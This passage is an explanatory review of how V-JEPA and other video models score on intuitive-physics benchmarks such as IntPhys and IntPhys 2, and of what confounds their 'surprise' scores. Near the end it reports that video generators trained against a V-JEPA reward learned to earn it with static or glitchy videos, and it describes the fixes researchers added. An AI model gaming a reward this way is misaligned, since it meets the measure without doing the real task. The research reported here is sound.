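COSMOS, a video generation model, gets 99.5% on IntPhys, so a model doesn't need V-JEPA's training objective to do well there. Its surprise score differs from V-JEPA's, though, because it measures how low a probability the model assigns to the coded frames that follow. DINO-world and SALT show that the encoder and its prediction targets don't have to change together during training. On GRASP, VideoMAEv2 beats one of the V-JEPA 2 models.

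The two rows for V-JEPA ViT-H differ by almost nine points on IntPhys and seven on GRASP. Garrido and colleagues had retrained the model with different position codes, so the weights may not be the same. Either way, a gap of a few points between models from different papers means little. Baldassarre and colleagues call these tests a sanity check rather than a benchmark because the results are so noisy. Bordes and colleagues consider IntPhys saturated, so they built a harder successor.

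### V-JEPA and people on IntPhys

Riochet and colleagues paid 540 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to rate IntPhys test videos from 1 (most implausible) to 6 (most plausible). Each person rated 40 videos in about seven minutes, and two people rated each video. The raters knew that some videos showed impossible events but not what kind. Garrido and colleagues compared these ratings with V-JEPA's maximum surprise for each single video. The table gives error rates in per cent. Guessing would give an error rate of 50%.

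| Property | Where the change happens | V-JEPA ViT-H | V-JEPA ViT-L | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | In view | 8.0 | 25.5 | 18.0 |
| Object permanence | Behind the screen | 28.1 | 47.8 | 30.0 |
| Shape constancy | In view | 11.9 | 29.9 | 22.0 |
| Shape constancy | Behind the screen | 29.7 | 47.8 | 30.0 |
| Continuity | In view | 7.8 | 26.0 | 28.0 |
| Continuity | Behind the screen | 43.9 | 49.0 | 47.0 |

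The larger model matches or outperforms people in every row. When the change happens behind the screen, its lead is small, and the smaller model scores close to chance. The comparison also depends on the scoring rule, since ViT-H does worse than people on permanence when average surprise is used instead of the maximum.

Equal error rates also don't imply equal understanding. Adults know that objects don't vanish, and Riochet and colleagues attribute the adults' mistakes to limited attention. For example, some people seem to have compared the number of objects at the beginning and the end, so they missed an object that disappeared only in the middle. People are well ahead on the other two benchmarks. They averaged 80% on GRASP, even though they judged single videos rather than pairs.

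On matched IntPhys videos, V-JEPA appears far more accurate than people. With average surprise, ViT-H made errors on less than 0.3% of comparisons for every property, while people's error rates ranged from 12.5% to 30%. Part of the margin may come from the official scoring, which compares the total score of the two possible videos in a set with that of the two impossible ones. This cancels more of the irrelevant variation than comparing one pair does. The scoring could also explain why a ViT-L had error rates of only 1–3% on the test set, while five ViT-Ls averaged about 15% on the development set.

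Even so, V-JEPA does much better than earlier networks on hidden changes. Riochet and colleagues trained two networks on IntPhys's own possible videos, with help from object outlines. On permanence, these networks had error rates of 7–17% when the change happened in view but about 50% when it happened behind the screen. V-JEPA ViT-H, which was not trained on any IntPhys videos, had an error rate of 0.56% on hidden changes.

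### What V-JEPA needs in order to learn this

Garrido and colleagues retrained V-JEPA with different masks, data and model sizes, and tested each version on IntPhys. Hiding patches at random positions instead of in large blocks lowered the score by about five points, compared with around 20 on ordinary video classification. The five-point drop is smaller than the standard deviation across the five ViT-L runs, which differed only in their random starting point, so the choice of mask may make no difference on IntPhys.

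The source of the training videos mattered much more. Among the single datasets, HowTo100M gave the best results, and the human-action clips of Kinetics gave results above chance. Training on Something-Something v2 alone left the model close to chance, which is odd because its clips show people handling objects. Lack of footage doesn't fully explain this result. The dataset has about 200,000 clips of a few seconds each, or very roughly 200 hours, and V-JEPA scored above 70% on every IntPhys property after training on only 128 hours of HowTo100M. DINO-world reached 79.3% on IntPhys when Baldassarre and colleagues trained its predictor on Something-Something v2 alone, but its encoder had already learned from a large collection of images. Perhaps these clips contain enough motion to train a predictor but too little variety to train an encoder from scratch.

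The claim that a week of video is enough is based on the 128-hour result, which counts only unique video. Garrido and colleagues kept the amount of training constant, at the equivalent of 30 years of video, so the model went through those 128 hours about 2,000 times. They also tried keeping every video but using only the middle section of each, which preserves the variety of scenes but reduces the variety of motion within them. This hurt performance more than dropping whole videos, but the model still did well with 2% of the frames, or about 2,600 hours.

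Larger models generally scored higher. The smallest, with 115 million parameters, still exceeded 85%.

### The argument about innate knowledge

Many developmental psychologists hold that humans have core knowledge: innate or very early systems for representing objects, space, number and other agents. As evidence, they cite how early infants pass tests of this knowledge and the similar abilities of other animals, including newly hatched chicks. Earlier AI models of intuitive physics often had comparable systems built in, such as ADEPT's list of objects and physics simulator. Garrido and colleagues argue, based on V-JEPA, that such knowledge need not be built in.

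Their argument assumes that a model understands a rule if its surprise is reliably higher for impossible events than for matched possible ones. The conclusion depends heavily on this premise. AI2, which made InfLevel, is more cautious about the premise and warns that tightly controlled videos leave room for shortcuts, so a low score shows a failure, but a high score has to be interpreted in light of how the model learned and what its design favours.

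The argument then depends on V-JEPA passing the tests. It passes for permanence, continuity and shape constancy, at least in short clips, but not clearly for solidity or collision. Solidity, the idea that objects cannot pass through one another, is central to the core-knowledge account of infants.

The next premise, that V-JEPA learned its expectations, is well supported, at least on IntPhys. Untrained networks stay within two points of chance there, and V-JEPA had no training on the benchmark or on object outlines. Its design and training videos may still have made rules about objects easier to learn, though neither amounts to a built-in rule. The design divides video into a regular grid and tracks where and when each patch occurs. The people who filmed the instructional videos chose what to point the camera at, and usually kept the important objects in view.

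Garrido and colleagues argue from the retraining experiments that the ability comes from a general principle, prediction in a learned representation space, rather than from a lucky design choice. The results for different masks and model sizes support this. The near-failure after training on Something-Something v2 shows that suitable training data is also necessary.

If all this holds, a general learning system can learn some expectations about objects without having them built in. Whether infants learn them the same way is a separate question. AI2 notes that babies as young as two and a half months detect some violations of continuity, and babies don't see the same week of events 2,000 times. A defender of core knowledge can accept these findings about V-JEPA and still hold that evolution gave humans some innate knowledge of objects.

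Garrido and colleagues concede that the model is limited to clips of three or four seconds and that it predicts only as an observer, with no way to take an action into account. They suggest that interactions between objects may require a hierarchical version of the model, or that a learner may have to handle objects itself. They also call for training on video that resembles what infants see. Su and colleagues tried this in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) and ended up doubting that watching is enough.

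*How One AI Model Creates a Physical Intuition of Its Environment*, in Quanta Magazine, reports the reactions of two scientists outside the project. The cognitive scientist Micha Heilbron found it compelling that a system can learn these expectations without innate assumptions. The neuroscientist Karl Friston thought V-JEPA was on the right track as a model of how brains learn, but objected that it has no proper representation of uncertainty. His objection applies to the surprise score, because V-JEPA makes a single prediction with no estimate of how likely it is to be right.

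## IntPhys 2: realistic scenes and longer occlusions

V-JEPA scored 98.3% on IntPhys, which uses short clips of plain objects. Bordes and colleagues built IntPhys 2 to test whether this performance holds up in realistic scenes where objects stay hidden for longer. It mostly does not. V-JEPA scored 53.8% on the new test, and V-JEPA 2, the best model in the study, scored 57.5%, while people scored 96.4%.

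### How the test works

IntPhys 2 keeps the four-video scheme of IntPhys, so an outcome that is possible in one setting is impossible in the other. In one solidity scene, a silver ball rolls down a path with or without a brick in its way.

| | The ball changes course | The ball rolls straight on |
|---|---|---|
| Brick in the way | Possible | Impossible: it passes through the brick |
| No brick | Impossible: nothing deflects it | Possible |

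As on IntPhys, the test is balanced so that a model scores 50% if it always predicts a ball that rolls straight better than one that is deflected. A model can score higher only if its prediction of the ball's path depends on whether the brick is there.

The other properties are permanence, continuity and immutability. Immutability means that objects keep their shape and surface (IntPhys tested only shape). Every scene involves an occlusion. In some scenes, the camera stays still while a rotating cup, a rising hot-air balloon or a sheet of fabric covers the object. In others, the camera moves behind a wall and comes back, or turns away from a box and back. Bordes and colleagues think the artificial-looking walls in IntPhys caused some of the mistakes people made there, and they wanted occlusions more like those in everyday life. The videos last about ten seconds and include longer occlusions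 than IntPhys, GRASP or InfLevel.

A game engine renders the scenes with realistic light and shadow. The main set has 253 scenes, or 1,012 videos, at three levels of difficulty. The easy scenes show brightly coloured spheres and cubes on a tiled floor under an open sky. The hard scenes show objects such as suitcases and air-conditioning units against busy backgrounds, sometimes with leaves moving in front of the camera. A held-out set adds 86 hard scenes. Its labels are secret, so a model cannot have learned the answers in training.

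### Scores for people and models

Three people rated each video from 1 (completely implausible) to 4 (very plausible), and the majority vote counted as the human answer. They first watched ten videos of possible events to get used to the look of the simulator, then rated up to 96 others in random order. Each person saw all four videos of a scene, which may have helped them spot the differences, but they had to rate every video on its own. The video models had the easier task of ranking matched pairs by average surprise. When Bordes and colleagues scored the models on single videos, the models came even closer to chance.

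The surprise score differs slightly from the one used on IntPhys. With a long window, the first prediction comes late in the video and can miss the violation, so the new procedure starts with a short context and lengthens it. This change does not explain the lower scores on IntPhys 2, since V-JEPA gets 53.8% with the new procedure and 53.0% with the old one.

| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
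|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA ViT-H | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 ViT-H | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Cosmos-4B (video generator) | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| VideoMAEv2 (pixel prediction) | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| GPT-4o | – | 53.8 | 53.2 |
| People | – | 96.4 | 92.4 |

The main set yields 506 pairs. If a model guesses, its accuracy has a standard deviation of √(0.25/506), or 2.2 percentage points, so 95% of the time it will score between 45.6% and 54.4%. V-JEPA, VideoMAEv2 and Cosmos all score within that range, while V-JEPA 2 scores 3.4 standard deviations above chance.

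These scores are also the best of about a dozen runs with different settings. The best of twelve independent rounds of guessing would average about 53.6%, which is almost exactly what V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 got. V-JEPA 2's score is harder to explain away, since the probability that any of twelve guessing runs would reach 57.5% is only about half a per cent. (Both calculations treat the pairs as independent, which is only roughly true because the same few kinds of staging recur throughout the set.)

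Each model had a single run on the held-out set, using the settings that worked best on the main set, so choosing the settings did not inflate the held-out scores. V-JEPA 2 scored 56.4%, which agrees well with its score on the main set. But with only 172 pairs, the standard deviation is 3.8 points, so this result would not be convincing by itself.

Later measurements of V-JEPA 2 ViT-H were lower. Xie and Alanwar measured 52.8% to 54.0% across six context lengths, and *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* reports 52%. None of these scores differs clearly from chance. The model is probably slightly better than chance, but 57.5% likely overstates its performance.

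The language models judged single videos, so each score is based on 1,012 answers and has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored clearly above chance. GPT-4o scored 2.4 standard deviations above chance, but picking the best run could produce a gap that large.

### Scores by property and camera

Bordes and colleagues also break the results down by property and by whether the camera moves. Here too they report the best setting for each model and subset.

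| Property | Camera | Pairs | V-JEPA | V-JEPA 2 | VideoMAEv2 | Cosmos | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanence | Fixed | 52 | 63.5 | 59.6 | 63.5 | 51.9 | 100 |
| Permanence | Moving | 68 | 67.6 | 57.4 | 50.0 | 41.2 | 99.3 |
| Immutability (as published) | Fixed | 52 | 51.9 | 55.8 | 54.8 | 51.0 | 97.1 |
| Immutability (as published) | Moving | 68 | 56.4 | 58.7 | 53.7 | 48.3 | 90.4 |
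| Continuity | Fixed | 52 | 50.0 | 57.7 | 65.4 | 53.8 | 99.0 |
| Continuity | Moving | 68 | 57.4 | 75.0 | 54.4 | 50.0 | 94.4 |
| Solidity | Fixed | 52 | 50.0 | 46.2 | 48.1 | 48.1 | 96.2 |
| Solidity | Moving | 94 | 52.1 | 58.5 | 59.6 | 55.3 | 95.2 |

The models' immutability figures appear to be a mistake in the published table. V-JEPA 2's moving-camera score is 58.72%, which is impossible with the 68 moving-camera immutability pairs because 39 correct answers would give 57.35% and 40 would give 58.82%. The score matches 175 correct answers out of 298, the number of moving-camera pairs across all four properties. The fixed-camera figures also fit all 208 fixed-camera pairs, and for V-JEPA 2 and Cosmos, the correct answers for the two camera types add up exactly to the overall score. So these rows almost certainly show each model's accuracy for a camera type across all properties, and the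 models' accuracy on immutability is unknown.

The other subsets are so small that scores from random guessing would have a standard deviation of five to seven percentage points. On 52 pairs, the best of twelve rounds of guessing would average about 61%, so the scores of 63% and 65% are unremarkable. V-JEPA's 67.6% on permanence is at most weak evidence that it performs better than chance.

V-JEPA 2 stood out on one subset, ranking 51 of 68 continuity pairs correctly when the camera moved, which is 4.1 standard deviations above chance. The choice of settings is unlikely to explain a score that high, even allowing for all the other subsets in which a high score could have appeared. But with a fixed camera, the model scored only 57.7% on continuity. It may be responding to something specific to the moving-camera scenes, which are staged differently.

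### Scores from 2026

Newer video models have not done much better. *PhiZero* (Shang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 56.3% for a model that translates the changes in a video into a sequence of symbols and picks the video whose sequence is more probable. The paper compares the model with V-JEPA but not with V-JEPA 2, whose published score is slightly higher.

*PhysMRV* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested four open multimodal language models, including Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. When asked only whether a video was plausible, the models scored between 48.0% and 50.1%. One, LLaVA-OneVision-2, labelled nearly every video plausible. Supplying the models with descriptions and physical rules drawn from other videos raised the best score to 54.0%. The models received only one frame per second, which limited what they could detect.

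These are fairly small models, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash are from 2024 and 2025, so the figures can't be used to predict how the strongest multimodal models of late 2026 would do.

### Why the scores fell

Bordes and colleagues point to memory as a notable cause of V-JEPA's failure. The model did best with windows of 16 frames at six frames per second, which cover 2.7 seconds. In most of the videos, that is too short to include both the object before it disappears and the moment it should reappear. A model can't detect a violation without the relevant frames, so much of V-JEPA's failure is not evidence about what it expects.

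Longer windows didn't help V-JEPA, however. In one simple scene, Bordes and colleagues gave it 20 context frames spaced ten frames apart, so the context included frames where the ball was visible. Its surprise rose when the ball entered and sped up, but when the ball was due to reappear, surprise was no higher in the impossible videos than in the possible ones.

V-JEPA 2 is the better test of the memory explanation, because its training included clips of up to 64 frames. It did best with eight-second windows of 48 frames. Xie and Alanwar used windows of the same length, with two to seven seconds of context, and still found almost nothing. So short windows may account for V-JEPA's score, but V-JEPA 2 seems to have trouble even when the input covers enough time. The encoders seem to be part of the problem, since classifiers trained on frozen features reached only about 55–68% on single videos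 in *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026).

Camera motion probably doesn't explain the lower accuracy on IntPhys 2. Overall, V-JEPA scored 51.9% with a fixed camera and 56.4% with a moving one, and V-JEPA 2 scored 55.8% and 58.7%. The stagings differ, so these scores don't prove that motion has no harmful effect, but accuracy is still far below that on IntPhys even when the camera is fixed.

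Rich textures and cluttered backgrounds don't explain much of the drop in accuracy either. On the easy scenes, which have plain scenery, V-JEPA scored 52% and V-JEPA 2 scored 54%, compared with 57% and 59% on the hard ones. With only about 50 easy pairs, noise could hide a moderate benefit from plain scenery, but not a return to 98%. Both models also learned from real footage, which looks more like the photorealistic objects in IntPhys 2 than the bare shapes in IntPhys.

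Cosmos may have the more basic problem of losing the ball before it predicts anything. It first compresses video into codes, and when Bordes and colleagues turned those codes back into pictures, the ball faded after a few frames even though it was still visible in the original. They suspect the ball is too small for the compression to preserve, though they call this speculative. If they are right, Cosmos's score has little to do with its understanding of physics.

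Another possibility is that the surprise score is too noisy for these videos. On IntPhys, violations raised average surprise so little that they were detectable only because the two videos in each pair were otherwise identical. In IntPhys 2, clouds and wind can vary between renderings of the same scene. Bordes and colleagues found that this variation had a minor effect compared with the overall rise and fall of surprise, but the effect of a violation may be just as small. Averaging surprise over a ten-second video also dilutes a brief rise.

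Getting better at IntPhys does not carry over to IntPhys 2. Xie and Alanwar trained V-JEPA 2's predictor further on simple synthetic scenes in which balls enter boxes. Its IntPhys score rose from 84.2% to 93.3%, but its IntPhys 2 score stayed between 51.2% and 54.2%.

### Training on a child's view of the world

Perhaps the models were trained on the wrong videos, since infants don't learn about objects from edited instructional clips. In December 2025, Su and colleagues reported testing this idea with SAYCam, which contains 472 hours of video from head cameras worn by three young children. The children were recorded for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months, and the videos show ordinary life at home, such as crawling or being carried.

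They trained a small V-JEPA on these recordings and compared it with three other models on the main set of IntPhys 2.

| Model | Training video | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA, small | SAYCam, 472 hours | 50% |
| VideoMAE | SAYCam | 53% |
| V-JEPA ViT-L | HowTo100M, 128 hours | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2 ViT-H | Mostly internet video, 1.73 million hours | 52% |

Su and colleagues say the child's-view data is 0.01% of what the leading models train on, but 472 hours out of 1.73 million is closer to 0.03%. They conclude that their model performs about as well as the others, and that changing the amount and kind of video may not be enough to produce intuitive physics.

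The first half of that conclusion is true but means very little. With 506 pairs, each score has a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, so the test can't reliably separate 50% from 54%. More importantly, a network with random weights should also score about 50%, so the match between the child-trained model and V-JEPA 2 is no evidence that they learned equally much. Su and colleagues' own model scored 50% even though they chose the best context length for each property.

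The results count against the idea that more video alone will solve the problem, since V-JEPA 2 trained on thousands of times as much video as the child-trained model and scored barely above chance. But they don't show that the kind of video is unimportant, because a real difference between training sets can't show up when all the scores are near chance. The models also differ in size and length of training, so even a clear gap in scores would have been hard to attribute to the data.

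IntPhys would suit this comparison better, because its scores do depend on the training videos. Training on 128 hours of HowTo100M was enough to score above 70% on every property. If a model of the same size trained on a child's home recordings scored well below 70%, that would suggest that home recordings are a poorer source of training data than instructional videos, at least for models that learn only from video.

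Su and colleagues suspect that the models are limited by learning only from watching. Children also move, reach for things and find out what happens, so the researchers propose adding records of movement and action to the video. The idea is reasonable, but their experiment doesn't test it, because none of the four models had such data. They also acknowledge that SAYCam captures only a small part of what a child sees. Two hours a week is a few per cent of a toddler's waking life, and the study doesn't show what a model would learn from the rest.

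## What else raises or lowers prediction error

A high surprise score means that V-JEPA predicted the coming representations badly. Treating the score as a response to a physical violation assumes that the prediction failed because the event was impossible, but predictions can also fail because something moves suddenly, the scene is busy or the colours are unusual. Several studies from 2026 try to separate these causes.

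### A ball above a platform or a gap

Hristov and colleagues rendered a ball falling towards a small platform that is either solid or split by a gap. In one ending, the ball stops at the height of the platform. In the other, it keeps falling until a lower platform catches it. Which ending is possible depends on the upper platform, but the model's error does not follow that rule:

| | The ball stops | The ball keeps falling |
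|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible, higher error | Impossible, lower error |
| Gap | Impossible, higher error | Possible, lower error |

The experiment has 256 configurations, which vary the ball's size, position and colour and the camera angle. V-JEPA 2 ViT-g receives the first 12 of 48 frames as context, ending just before the ball reaches the platform. The two endings for a given platform share these frames, so the model makes the same prediction for both, and their scores differ only because the outcomes differ.

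Over the gap, the impossible ending scored 0.0069 higher than the possible one, as it should. On the solid platform, it scored 0.0067 lower. The confidence intervals extend only about 0.0007 to either side, so noise explains neither result. Testing only the gap would have led to the conclusion that the model expects unsupported balls to fall, and testing only the platform to the conclusion that it expects balls to pass through solid objects.

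Stopping raised the error by almost the same amount on the solid platform and over the gap. If the prediction took the platform into account, stopping should raise the error less when the platform is solid. When Hristov and colleagues shifted the colours throughout each clip, stopping raised the error by 0.0078 on the solid platform and 0.0075 over the gap, reversing the slight difference between the settings. The simplest explanation is that the predictor expects the fall to continue regardless of what lies below, although the experiment doesn't establish this.

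The same clips produced the poor threshold result described earlier. Its balanced accuracy of 53.9% (the average for possible and impossible clips) conceals two very different results:

| Setting | Possible clips flagged as impossible | Impossible clips missed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | 100% | 45.7% | 27.1% |
| Gap | 37.9% | 0.8% | 80.7% |
| Both | 69% | 23.2% | 53.9% |

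Moving the threshold would not solve the problem, because no single threshold works in both settings. On the solid platform, a randomly chosen impossible clip scored higher than a randomly chosen possible one only 8% of the time, compared with 88% over the gap.

The experiment covers one kind of scene and one model size. Xie and Alanwar found that ViT-H did far better than ViT-g on IntPhys. It might also do better on the platform test, but Hristov and colleagues did not test ViT-H there.

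### Stillness, colour and motion

Hristov and colleagues also measured error on 192 videos from Physion++, a simulated benchmark for inferring properties such as mass from how objects move. These videos show how the score responds to ordinary changes, since they are not built around violations. The researchers cut each video into 16-frame windows and compared each window with versions that repeat a single frame 16 times.

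The frozen versions had a higher error than the originals, by 0.028 on average, even though a video in which nothing moves ought to be easy to predict. About 84% of the original windows had an error no higher than the average of their frozen versions. Shifting every hue throughout a window lowered the error by 0.0031, and darkening the whole window lowered it by 0.0027, although neither change affects how anything moves.

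These tests used the smaller ViT-L and the software that leaks information about future frames into the context. The results therefore apply to a score that people can easily compute by accident, and a proper forecast might behave differently. A completely frozen clip is also an unusual input. Repeating a frame removes the clip's motion but also changes its content and history, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of motion.

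In unaltered Physion++ videos, prediction error tends to be higher when there is more motion. Across 273 windows from ten videos, the correlation between the error and the average pixel change between consecutive frames was 0.60. Six of the ten videos also had a window with high error in which almost nothing moved, so a peak in the error isn't reliable evidence that anything happened.

Xie and Alanwar found a similar dependence on motion in filmed magic tricks, which are a natural test because they show events that look impossible. They used clips from three collections with human surprise ratings and tracked the prediction error of all three V-JEPA 2 sizes over time. They tried several context lengths, measured the error around the performer's hands and at the moment of the reveal, and adjusted it for motion. None of these measures matched the moments people found surprising any better than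 the amount of visible movement (motion energy) did.

Magic tricks are a demanding test because the object is typically hidden for 1.5 seconds in one collection and 3 seconds in another. These durations come from automatic labels that nobody checked by hand. The clips also have no matched versions without the trick, so the error from ordinary movement can't cancel out. The result is little evidence of how the model would rank matched pairs, but it is evidence against using the raw error to find surprising moments in real footage.

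### Unusual motion or an impossible event?

An object that jumps across the screen breaks a physical rule, but it also moves in a way that almost never occurs in natural video. A model could therefore produce a high error just because the motion is rare. In *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, a poster at the Vision Sciences Society's annual meeting, Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026) tried to separate the two explanations by transforming videos from GRASP and IntPhys.

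They flipped videos left to right, flipped them upside down or played them backwards, and they argue that all three transformations preserve the low-level statistics of motion. A left–right flip also leaves the physics intact, but the other two can make an event that involves gravity or momentum impossible, for example by showing a ball falling upwards.

On GRASP, V-JEPA's prediction error was high for upside-down and reversed videos, which can violate physical laws, but not for left–right flips, which don't. On IntPhys, it was high only for left–right flips.

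Both results are hard to interpret. An upside-down video has its floor at the top and its shadows in odd places, so a model trained on upright footage could predict it poorly even without representing gravity, which weakens the favourable GRASP result. On IntPhys, it may be reasonable that reversing the videos did not raise the error, since a ball rolling at a steady speed looks equally possible in either direction. But no physical rule explains why a left–right flip should raise the error. The published abstract does not report how large these differences were.

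Xu and Cai marked the patches and frames where the violation is visible and compared the prediction error there with the error over the whole frame. For one small V-JEPA model, the two measures often disagreed.

The choice of measure can also change which model scores higher. On the continuity videos of Physical Concepts, the small V-JEPA trained on the SAYCam recordings scored about 80% with the whole-frame measure and only 54% with the local one. The original ViT-H scored about five points higher with the local measure than with the whole-frame one. The SAYCam model therefore leads by 12 points on the whole-frame measure but trails by 19 on the local one.

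The local measure has its own bias. If an object vanishes, the marked patches contain a moving object in the possible video and empty background in the impossible one. The background may be easier to predict, which would make the possible video look more surprising. Xu and Cai show an IntPhys pair in which three of the four models had a higher error for the possible video in these patches. They suggest the object's motion as a cause.

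Error outside the marked patches can also be relevant. Each token's vector reflects the rest of the clip, so a vanished ball can change the representation of the floor around it. Some of the cases in which only the whole-frame score was correct may therefore be responses to the violation. Local scoring is a useful second measurement, but it can't determine whether a whole-frame result is valid.

### What matched videos cancel

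Matched videos remove many of these influences because the error from shared colours, backgrounds and camera movement mostly cancels out. But the platform experiment shows that one matched pair isn't enough. On the solid platform, the impossible ending has a lower prediction error than the possible one, even though the two videos are identical until the ending.

The remedy is to cross the outcome with the setting, as IntPhys and IntPhys 2 do with their sets of four videos. A simple preference for one kind of motion therefore can't explain V-JEPA's high score on IntPhys. Crossing the videos doesn't fully answer the objection about unusual motion, because both impossible videos in a set may contain a visible jump. The IntPhys videos in which the change happens behind a screen are better evidence, because nothing visibly jumps and the only violation is that what was there before doesn't match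 what is there after. On these videos, the original V-JEPA ViT-H still got nearly all of the matched comparisons for permanence right.

Even on well-matched videos, accuracy can improve for reasons that have little to do with object persistence. Xie and Alanwar trained the predictor of V-JEPA 2 ViT-H for 3,000 steps on synthetic scenes in which every object jumps to a random position in every frame. A model can't learn from these scenes that objects move along continuous paths, but V-JEPA 2's IntPhys accuracy still rose from 84.2% to 88.7%. Training on scenes in which nothing moves raised accuracy to 93.8%. Familiarity with the look of simple rendered scenes probably explains part of the gain, since it would make ordinary content easier to predict and the effect of a violation easier to detect.

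### Surprise as a reward for generated video

Choosing generated videos with a low V-JEPA error makes their physics more realistic by several measures, which suggests that the error reflects more than irrelevant features of a video. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the method that won the PhysicsIQ Challenge, a competition in which video generators have to continue real physical events, in *Improving the physics of video generation with VJEPA-2 reward signal*. They used V-JEPA 2 to guide MAGI-1, an existing generator, produced 16 candidates for each event and kept the one with the lowest average surprise. The PhysicsIQ score rose from 56.31 to 62.64 when the generator received the beginning of the video, and from 30.23 to 36.86 when it received a single image.

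PhysicsIQ compares each five-second continuation with footage of what really happened. Its score combines pixel error with three measures of how well the moving regions overlap, based on where, when and how much things move. The score does not use V-JEPA. A frozen video would score badly because it would have no moving regions to match the real ones.

*Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to other generators and compared V-JEPA 2 with other ways of choosing among 16 candidate videos. One used VideoMAE's error in predicting pixels. Another used how strongly the output of Qwen3-VL, a language model, favoured "yes" when the prompt asked whether the physics was good.

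| Generator and input | No selection | Chosen by V-JEPA 2 | Chosen by VideoMAE | Chosen by Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGI-1, video | 55.2 | 60.3 | 54.7 | 54.4 |
| MAGI-1, image | 29.8 | 36.6 | 30.0 | 30.2 |
| Wan2.2, image | 38.3 | 44.4 | 37.9 | 38.5 |
| Sora 2, image | 42.3 | 46.4 | 42.9 | 42.5 |

V-JEPA 2 gained four to seven points in every row, while the alternatives gained less than one point or lost points. Almost all of the gain came from selection. Using the gradient of the surprise score to steer MAGI-1 during generation changed the results by 0.2 points or less on its own and took about five times the compute. Combining steering with selection brought the first row to 62.0.

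Human raters preferred the new videos by a smaller margin. Five annotators compared videos from ordinary sampling with videos from the combined method. Excluding ties, they judged the new MAGI-1 video more physically plausible in 54.9% of comparisons on PhysicsIQ, where 50% would mean no preference. For videos generated from text prompts, the figure was 59.3%. The paper also reports 58.7% and 69.6%, described as counting each tie as half a win. Counting ties that way can only move a result closer to 50%, so the two sets of figures can't both follow the stated definitions, and it is safer to rely on the smaller ones.

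For text-prompted videos, selection by V-JEPA 2 may also favor videos that follow the prompt less closely. An automatic judge, a language model that accepts video, judged 25.0% of the ordinary MAGI-1 videos physically consistent, and 32.8% when V-JEPA 2 had chosen among eight candidates. But the share that followed the prompt well fell from 54.4% to 45.3%. Yuan and colleagues point out that the reward contains no information about the prompt. A candidate that leaves out a difficult event may also be easier to predict, which would raise its reward. However, human raters saw no such decline for MAGI-1 and only a slight one for another generator.

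Selecting videos with V-JEPA 2 didn't help with a bottle that overflows or a balloon that explodes when a match touches it. These events are possible but abrupt, so the failures fit the other evidence about sudden changes. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the surprise score mixes physical plausibility with other perceptual factors. Raters also preferred the visual quality of the selected videos, so some of the improvement in apparent physics may come from fewer visual glitches.

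Yuan and colleagues used ViT-g, which failed the platform test and came close to chance in Xie and Alanwar's IntPhys runs. As a reward for MAGI-1, it did at least as well as ViT-H, with PhysicsIQ scores of 59.9 to 60.8 across settings, compared with 57.1 to 60.0. A surprise score can apparently help pick the best of several generated videos even if it doesn't reliably separate possible from impossible events. Generated videos often contain gross errors, such as objects that melt or duplicate, and a selector can do well by avoiding those.

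### Training a generator against the score

Selection leaves the generator unchanged. Training it to earn a high reward is riskier, because the generator can learn to exploit whatever else lowers the error. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PAVXploreRL*, trained a robot-video generator with a reward from an action-conditioned version of V-JEPA 2, and report that the reward tends to favour static videos. They correct for this with a second prediction that assumes the robot does nothing:

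Corrected reward = reward given the real actions − λ × reward given no action

The factor λ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. A video of a motionless robot matches the no-action prediction well, so the subtraction removes much of its advantage.

In *PhysForce*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the same problem with a generator that shows how objects respond to pushes and wind. Static videos and visual artefacts could earn high rewards. They added a filter that rejects videos with too little or too much motion or poor image quality, and they gave more weight to V-JEPA's error in regions that respond to the force. The table gives their ablation results for these additions, measured as the overlap between generated and true motion on 80 test cases, weighted by the amount of motion.

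| Training | Motion overlap |
|---|---|
| Before training with the V-JEPA reward | 0.538 |
| Reward without the filter | 0.519 |
| Reward without the regional weighting | 0.545 |
| Reward with both | 0.614 |

When either addition was missing, training on the V-JEPA reward produced almost no gain by this measure. The gain in the last row is therefore evidence for the whole system rather than for the raw surprise score alone.

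These reports seem to contradict the Physion++ test, in which frozen clips had a higher error than moving ones. The set-ups differ in the model, the scoring and the kind of video. A still video from a generator is compared with moving videos that may contain glitches, whereas a frozen Physion++ window is compared with a clean simulation. The effect of stillness on the error therefore depends on the set-up, and a correction that helps in one setting may make results worse in another.

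### Claims a surprise score can support

A higher surprise score on its own shows only that the model predicted one video's representations less accurately than another's. To claim that the prediction depends on a physical fact, such as whether a platform is solid, researchers need crossed videos and separate results for each setting. The original V-JEPA ViT-H meets this standard on IntPhys for permanence, continuity and shape constancy in short clips. V-JEPA 2 ViT-g does not meet it for support or solidity in the platform experiment.

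To detect violations in single videos using the score, Hristov and colleagues recommend fixing a threshold in advance and reporting false alarms and misses on new scenes. No V-JEPA model has yet had low enough error rates on such a test to make a useful alarm. Ranking generated videos is less demanding, since a selector only has to be right more often than chance to improve the average result, and there is good evidence that the score can do this.

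A model may have the relevant information even if its score is low or misleading. The error combines the predictor's mistakes about the ball with all its other mistakes, and the encoder may represent facts that the predictor never uses. In the same study by Hristov and colleagues, a linear classifier trained on ViT-g's frozen features distinguished possible from impossible IntPhys 2 videos with about 58% accuracy, modestly above chance.

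## Reading frozen features with linear and attentive probes

Probes are small classifiers that researchers train on a model's frozen features. They don't use the predictor, so they can detect information that doesn't affect the surprise score. On IntPhys, probes on V-JEPA 2 distinguish possible from impossible videos with about 85–95% accuracy. On IntPhys 2, most do only slightly better than chance, and one study finds no usable signal.

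### How the two kinds of probe work

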